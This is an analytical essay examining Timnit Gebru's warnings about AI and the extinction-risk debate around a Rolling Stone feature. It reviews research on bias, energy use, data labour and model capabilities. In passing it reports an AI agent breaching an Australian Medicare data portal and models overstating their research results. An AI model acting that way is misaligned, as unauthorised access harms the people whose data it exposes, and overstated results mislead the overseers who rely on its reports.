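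One of OpenAI's incidents fits both sides of the contrast O'Neil draws. In June 2026 an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Someone with Hinton's worries would see software acting outside its makers' control, while Gebru would presumably see a faulty product and a company that should answer for it.

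Even if extinction were still wholly hypothetical, that would not refute Hinton's claim, which was about how bad a takeover would be. O'Neil and the other critics mostly reply by pointing out which harms are certain. A small chance of something terrible can matter more than a certain but smaller harm, depending on how small the chance is and whether anyone can reduce it now. The feature barely discusses how to weigh the two, which is where Hinton and his critics actually disagree.

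Hinton also uses "existential" to mean a threat to the whole species, while O'Neil and Whittaker use it to mean a threat to the lives and livelihoods of particular people. O'Neil writes that the effects of racism and sexism on real people are "an existential concern", and Whittaker imagines Hinton saying that such harms "aren't existential to me". Wrongful arrest can be existential in their sense, but that doesn't contradict Hinton's claim.

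### Does fear of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction claim is the premise Gebru's allies repeat most often. Whittaker said the "ghost stories" about AI draw attention away from the handful of corporations that control it. Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of the industry, restated the claim after Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus argued that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse.

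The best direct test of the distraction claim is by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, whose *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. If the claim held for ordinary readers, those who saw the catastrophic headlines should have become less worried about harms such as bias.

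Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is fairly strong evidence against the claim as it applies to public opinion. It is much weaker evidence about the people Gebru and Whittaker have in mind. Someone answering a survey can worry about two things at once, but a legislature has limited time, a foundation has a limited budget and a newspaper has one front page. A few headlines in an experiment also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. Testing the claim about institutions would mean tracking what regulators worked on, or where research money went, as talk of extinction grew.

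Some of the evidence in O'Neil's own reporting counts against her. President Biden invited Buolamwini to a closed-door roundtable in the summer of 2023, soon after the extinction letter, and she used it to raise the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested. That August the White House supported a public event, co-led by Chowdhury's organisation, at which thousands of people tested eight companies' language models for bias and other flaws. So two of the five women got the government's attention while extinction was in the headlines. O'Neil's feature was also a response to Hinton's warnings, so at least in this instance, talk of extinction brought Gebru more coverage.

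On the other side, O'Neil cites the safety commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in July 2023, which were voluntary and had no enforcement mechanism. Her account doesn't show that fear of extinction made them weak, and ordinary lobbying would explain their weakness just as well.

The claim also has supporters whom Gebru might not welcome. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told the Associated Press in May 2023 that talk of an "extinction-level event" was harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts". Cohere sells language models, so it has an obvious reason to prefer that people stop discussing whether such models could kill people.

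The survey experiments didn't test Gebru's separate point about responsibility. Companies could use frightening talk about autonomous machines to avoid blame even if the public went on worrying about bias. The Medicare breach is a small counterexample. Australia's government responded by planning tougher rules for the industry, so blaming the agent would not have helped OpenAI much.

### Who profits from the warnings?

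The profit argument is that a product that could destroy humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, so a warning about it also advertises it. Richard Seymour makes this case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), where he writes that insiders who warn of extinction are calling their own work supremely important and deserving of unprecedented investment. Anthropic's share sale fits the pattern. As Kornbluh notes, the company warned in its filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", and it still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks, and investors may have bought despite the warning.

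Gebru's account of the companies' motive is hard to test. She told Duran that they were amplifying the rhetoric because of approaching share sales and defence contracts, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to sell shares. If selling and not selling shares both count as evidence of the same motive, it isn't clear what would count against it.

The letter's signers also had differing interests. Hinton had left Google by the time he made his warnings, but he had money in the industry. The Associated Press reported that he had invested in Cohere, and Whittaker suggested that he had many more such investments. Yet Cohere's chief executive, Gomez, said that fears like Hinton's were "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. If Hinton was trying to raise the value of his stake, he chose a message that Gomez considered harmful.

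Chowdhury's complaint fits Hinton better. He told Tapper in 2023 that tech companies were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control, which is close to the attitude she described. He has since become much more critical of the industry. In a later interview with Tapper, reported by The Daily Beast, he said the tech lobby would rather have no regulations and called Trump's attempt to prevent them "crazy".

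The fear extends beyond famous people and executives. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey of thousands of researchers who had published at a leading AI conference, in which roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress. Many of them presumably benefit from interest in AI, but most don't run companies that need to raise billions. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and also fears advanced AI, never took a job with a tech giant. He had warned about biased data, job losses and automated weapons for years, so he doesn't fit O'Neil's division between people who care about present harms and people who fear the future.

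The profit argument is much stronger against Altman and Amodei. They run companies that sell the technology they warn about, and both want a say in how governments regulate it. O'Neil cites TIME's report that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law. That is better evidence for Gebru's charge than anything in the extinction letter, because it shows OpenAI privately asking for weaker rules while Altman publicly called for action.

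Amodei's more recent position is harder to reconcile with Gebru's charge that he wanted self-regulation. A month after she made it, he called for binding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal would end self-regulation for the most advanced models, including Anthropic's.

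It doesn't settle the matter, because companies can capture binding rules too, for example by supporting requirements only large firms can afford. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Gebru uses the same phrase for companies escaping the law. Whether either is right will depend on details such as who chooses the evaluators and whether smaller developers must pay the same costs.

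Even a well-designed version of Amodei's plan would not address most of Gebru's concerns, because it deals with how labs train and test powerful models. It would not help people whom facial recognition systems misidentify, or the content moderators in Kenya, some of whom O'Neil reports took home as little as $1.32 an hour for work that helped train ChatGPT. Gebru wants companies to answer for such harms under existing laws, which governments could enforce whether or not they adopt Amodei's plan.

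## What did she warn about, and how have the warnings held up?

Gebru's best-known warnings come from two papers, only one of which reported new evidence. She and her colleagues have mostly been right about bias, data work and misplaced trust. They were also right to worry about energy, although one of their main figures was far too high. Their claim about what language models can do has held up worst.

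### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that labels a face in a photo as male or female. Most people in the existing test sets were light-skinned. In one set released by the US government, only 4.4% of the subjects were darker-skinned women, so a product could get most of them wrong and still score well.

The two researchers built a more balanced set from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into a lighter and a darker half. They then tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the error rates.

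| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The African photos were generally of lower quality, which might have explained the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the photos were consistent and the members' skin types varied most. The pattern remained, and every mistake Microsoft's product made there was on a darker-skinned woman.

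O'Neil, in Rolling Stone, reports the two famous figures, 34.7% and 0.8%, which are the worst results for each group and come from different companies. She also writes "white men" where the study has lighter-skinned men, and calls it a project about facial recognition, which normally means identifying a person. The study measured errors in guessing gender, not how often police software picks the wrong suspect. She gives a shortage of Black and brown faces in the training data as one cause of the errors. That is plausible, but the companies hadn't disclosed their training data, and the study's explanation was more cautious.

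The audit seems to have changed the products. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated it for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit hadn't covered, had a rate of about 31%.

O'Neil makes a clearer mistake about the law. After describing facial recognition at American airports, she writes that the European Union had "already" banned this type of public use. No such ban was in force in August 2023. The European Parliament had voted for one that June, but only as its negotiating position on the AI Act. The final law's ban took effect in February 2025. It covers police use of live facial recognition to identify people in public, with exceptions such as searching for missing people, and doesn't stop an airport from comparing a traveller's face with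 a passport photo.

### Who warned first?

Even Gender Shades had predecessors. It cites a 2012 study which found that face-recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. Gender Shades was new in measuring gender and skin type together. Buolamwini also started the project before Gebru joined. By O'Neil's account, Buolamwini had already been testing face software when she approached Gebru as a mentor.

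*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reported no new experiments. Its emissions figures came from Emma Strubell and colleagues, and its argument about meaning came from an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller. According to ENN, an environmental news site, Bender said the 2021 paper was the first exhaustive review of the literature on these risks.

The most shocking evidence in the Rolling Stone feature is a set of sentences completed by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and published by Emily Sheng and colleagues in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019). GPT-2 continued "the woman worked as" with "a prostitute under the name of Hariya", and "the man worked as" with a car salesman. O'Neil credits "a group of California scientists", but readers could easily miss that the examples come from a different paper, because she puts them in the middle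 of her account of Gebru's.

Gebru also wasn't among the first researchers on fairness, since she was still mainly building AI in early 2017, as Simonite reported. She doesn't claim otherwise, and told O'Neil that this was "a movement that's been more than a decade in the making", which means it began before she joined.

"Early warner" is still fair if it means early compared with the public and most of the industry. Gender Shades appeared nearly five years before ChatGPT, and Stochastic Parrots appeared 20 months before it. Stochastic Parrots had no new results, but its warning was still useful because it brought scattered findings together while companies were deciding how large to make their models, and because most of its authors worked for one of those companies.

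### Bias learned from training text

"Stochastic Parrots" begins its argument about bias with who writes the text that models learn from. GPT-2's training data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Women and girls made up between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Filtering could skew the data further. The filter for one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, including pages by gay and transgender people who use some of those words about themselves.

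The authors concluded that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views were more common in the training data than in the population. They inferred this from who is online and what filters remove, since nobody had counted the views. They had firmer evidence about what models produce, citing experiments in which models like GPT-3 wrote toxic sentences in response to harmless prompts.

O'Neil retells this part of the paper at length and mostly accurately, but she lists Wikipedia, Twitter and Reddit among the sources "feeding GPT-2", confusing Reddit posts with the pages they linked to. OpenAI had also removed Wikipedia from that model's training data.

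Companies have since trained their models to avoid offensive answers, and a current chatbot would be very unlikely to complete Sheng's sentences as GPT-2 did. But subtler bias remained at least into 2025. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted psychological tests of implicit bias for eight models that had been trained to behave well. They found stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, including links between race and criminality and between gender and science.

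Other results fit the warning less well. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) gave leading models realistic hiring tasks with details such as a company's name and culture. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. If models simply repeated the internet's prejudices, they should have favoured white candidates and men. The most likely explanation is that later training overcorrected, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

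Gebru restated the original argument to Democracy Now! in August 2026, saying that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male". This still explains well where the bias starts, but it explains less about a finished product, because its makers have spent months changing how it responds. Her broader point, that someone has to test these systems on particular groups of people, applies whichever groups the bias favors.

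### Energy and environmental cost

Bender and colleagues wrote that environmental cost should be "the first consideration" for models of this size. They cited an estimate by Strubell's team that developing one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person.

That estimate was far too high. David Patterson and colleagues, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), calculated that the work had emitted about 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Strubell's team had assumed that the developers searched for a good design using full-size models, but they had used small ones. Google's equipment was also more efficient than the team had assumed. Jeff Dean, who had objected to Gebru's paper, was one of Patterson's co-authors and had an interest in a low number, but the group also had Google's own records, which Strubell's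 team lacked.

"Stochastic Parrots" made two other points that didn't depend on the figure. It asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to bear the environmental harm from English-language models when nobody was building similar ones in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. It also said that running a popular model might eventually use far more energy than training it, which was a good prediction to make before any chatbot had hundreds of millions of users.

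Total electricity consumption has since become large. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030. Those totals cover all data centres, but the agency expected AI to be the main reason for the growth. Epoch AI, a research group, put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). At full power, its computers would use as much electricity in an hour and a half as Patterson's team estimated for training GPT-3.

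A single request uses little energy, though. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television, and that this had fallen 33-fold in a year. Dean's side was right that efficiency would improve a great deal, but Gebru's side was right that this wouldn't keep total energy use down. The energy used by one chatbot question is not worth feeling guilty about, but a town deciding whether to host a data centre has good reason to look at the numbers.

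O'Neil leaves this warning out, which is odd for a feature about warnings that nobody heeded. By November 2026 it was prominent enough for Duran to make the "devastating environmental toll" of data centres a main topic of his podcast with Gebru. In his summary, she says the data centres "aren't really necessary". That depends on what people want from AI. Small models are enough for many jobs, such as the language tools Gebru admires, but the most capable systems of 2026 needed enormous amounts of computing.

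### Low-paid data work

After leaving Google, Gebru began publicly discussing the people who label data and screen disturbing material for AI companies, a subject the Stochastic Parrots paper does not cover. She wrote an essay for the magazine Noema, "The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence", with Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon worker, and Milagros Miceli. As quoted in KQED's *The Fight for “Ethical AI” and the Hidden Laborers Behind Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that "millions of underpaid workers around the world" keep AI systems going, doing repetitive tasks in precarious conditions.

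Her own Street View project had depended on online contractors for this kind of work, and Simonite notes that people were paid small sums to tag pictures for ImageNet, her adviser's famous database.

Other people did much of the reporting. O'Neil's figure of $1.32 an hour in Rolling Stone matches a January 2023 TIME investigation by Billy Perrigo, who had profiled Gebru a year earlier. He found that Kenyan workers who labelled material for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. O'Neil writes that moderators watched videos of murders and child abuse to train ChatGPT, but Perrigo reports that workers on that project read passages of text. She seems to have merged their experience with that of people who moderated Facebook videos for the same contractor, though workers in both groups were traumatised. O'Neil credits DAIR with its own reporting on data workers in Argentina, who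 saw disturbing images and violent language while reviewing content that an algorithm had flagged.

It's hard to check the "millions". The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work, but most of them weren't labelling data for AI.

Pay now varies widely. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that one contractor paid American workers a starting rate of $16 an hour to rate answers from Google's AI, and that many of them complained of tight deadlines. A month later Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models, said it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. As models improved, companies needed more experts who could correct them. "Underpaid" is therefore a poor description of part of the industry, but the higher pay for experts did not help the Kenyan workers, and people still do the lower-paid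 jobs. The warning holds for these workers, and Gebru's institute has produced more of its own evidence for it than for her other warnings.

### Fluent text mistaken for understanding

In the paper, Bender and colleagues used the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a language model, which they described as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning". They wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when such models do well on tests. They based this partly on other researchers' work, which had shown that models exploited accidental clues in the questions and did worse once the clues were removed. They also argued that a model trained only on text has access to the form of language but not to what it refers to.

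In Rolling Stone, O'Neil called language models "a sophisticated application of predictive text", and Rumman Chowdhury and her colleagues called them "spicy autocorrect".

This was wrong about what the models could do. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that, for points on a flat surface, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out, which was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

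Accidental clues can't explain these results. Testing on training data, which Gebru complained about to Scientific American in June 2026, can't explain them either, because no training data contained a disproof that nobody had found. In the same interview, a month after the Erdős result, she said of the industry's reliance on unlimited data and chips, "I think you cannot innovate that way."

A defender of the paper could reply that it defines meaning by what a speaker intends to communicate, and that proving a theorem doesn't show a model intends anything. That's a reasonable position, and mathematics can't settle it. But under that definition, we can predict very little from "no understanding" about which tasks a model will fail at. "Predictive text" also describes only the first stage of these systems' training, because developers have since trained them heavily on problems with checkable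 answers. Angwin printed a reply to Gebru from Steven Johnson, and on this question Johnson was right that language models were more than hype.

Her complaint to Democracy Now! in October 2026 about "faulty, unreliable systems" has held up much better. A system can prove a great theorem and still get ordinary things wrong. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries check about 3,000 answers to news questions from four popular assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Newer models would probably do better. But in Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), two strong models trying to match a recent human-invented training method achieved only 15% and 2% of its gain, and then overstated their results.

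The paper's warning about trust has held up best. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that people assume whoever produced a fluent sentence meant it and will answer for it, but with a language model neither may be true. Its example was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation was readable, so the police couldn't tell from the text that it was wrong.

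Lawyers have since made the same mistake with chatbots. By late 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 cases worldwide in which someone had given a court AI-generated material containing errors such as invented precedents. Mathematicians, by contrast, accepted the Erdős disproof because experts had checked each step, not because the model wrote convincingly.
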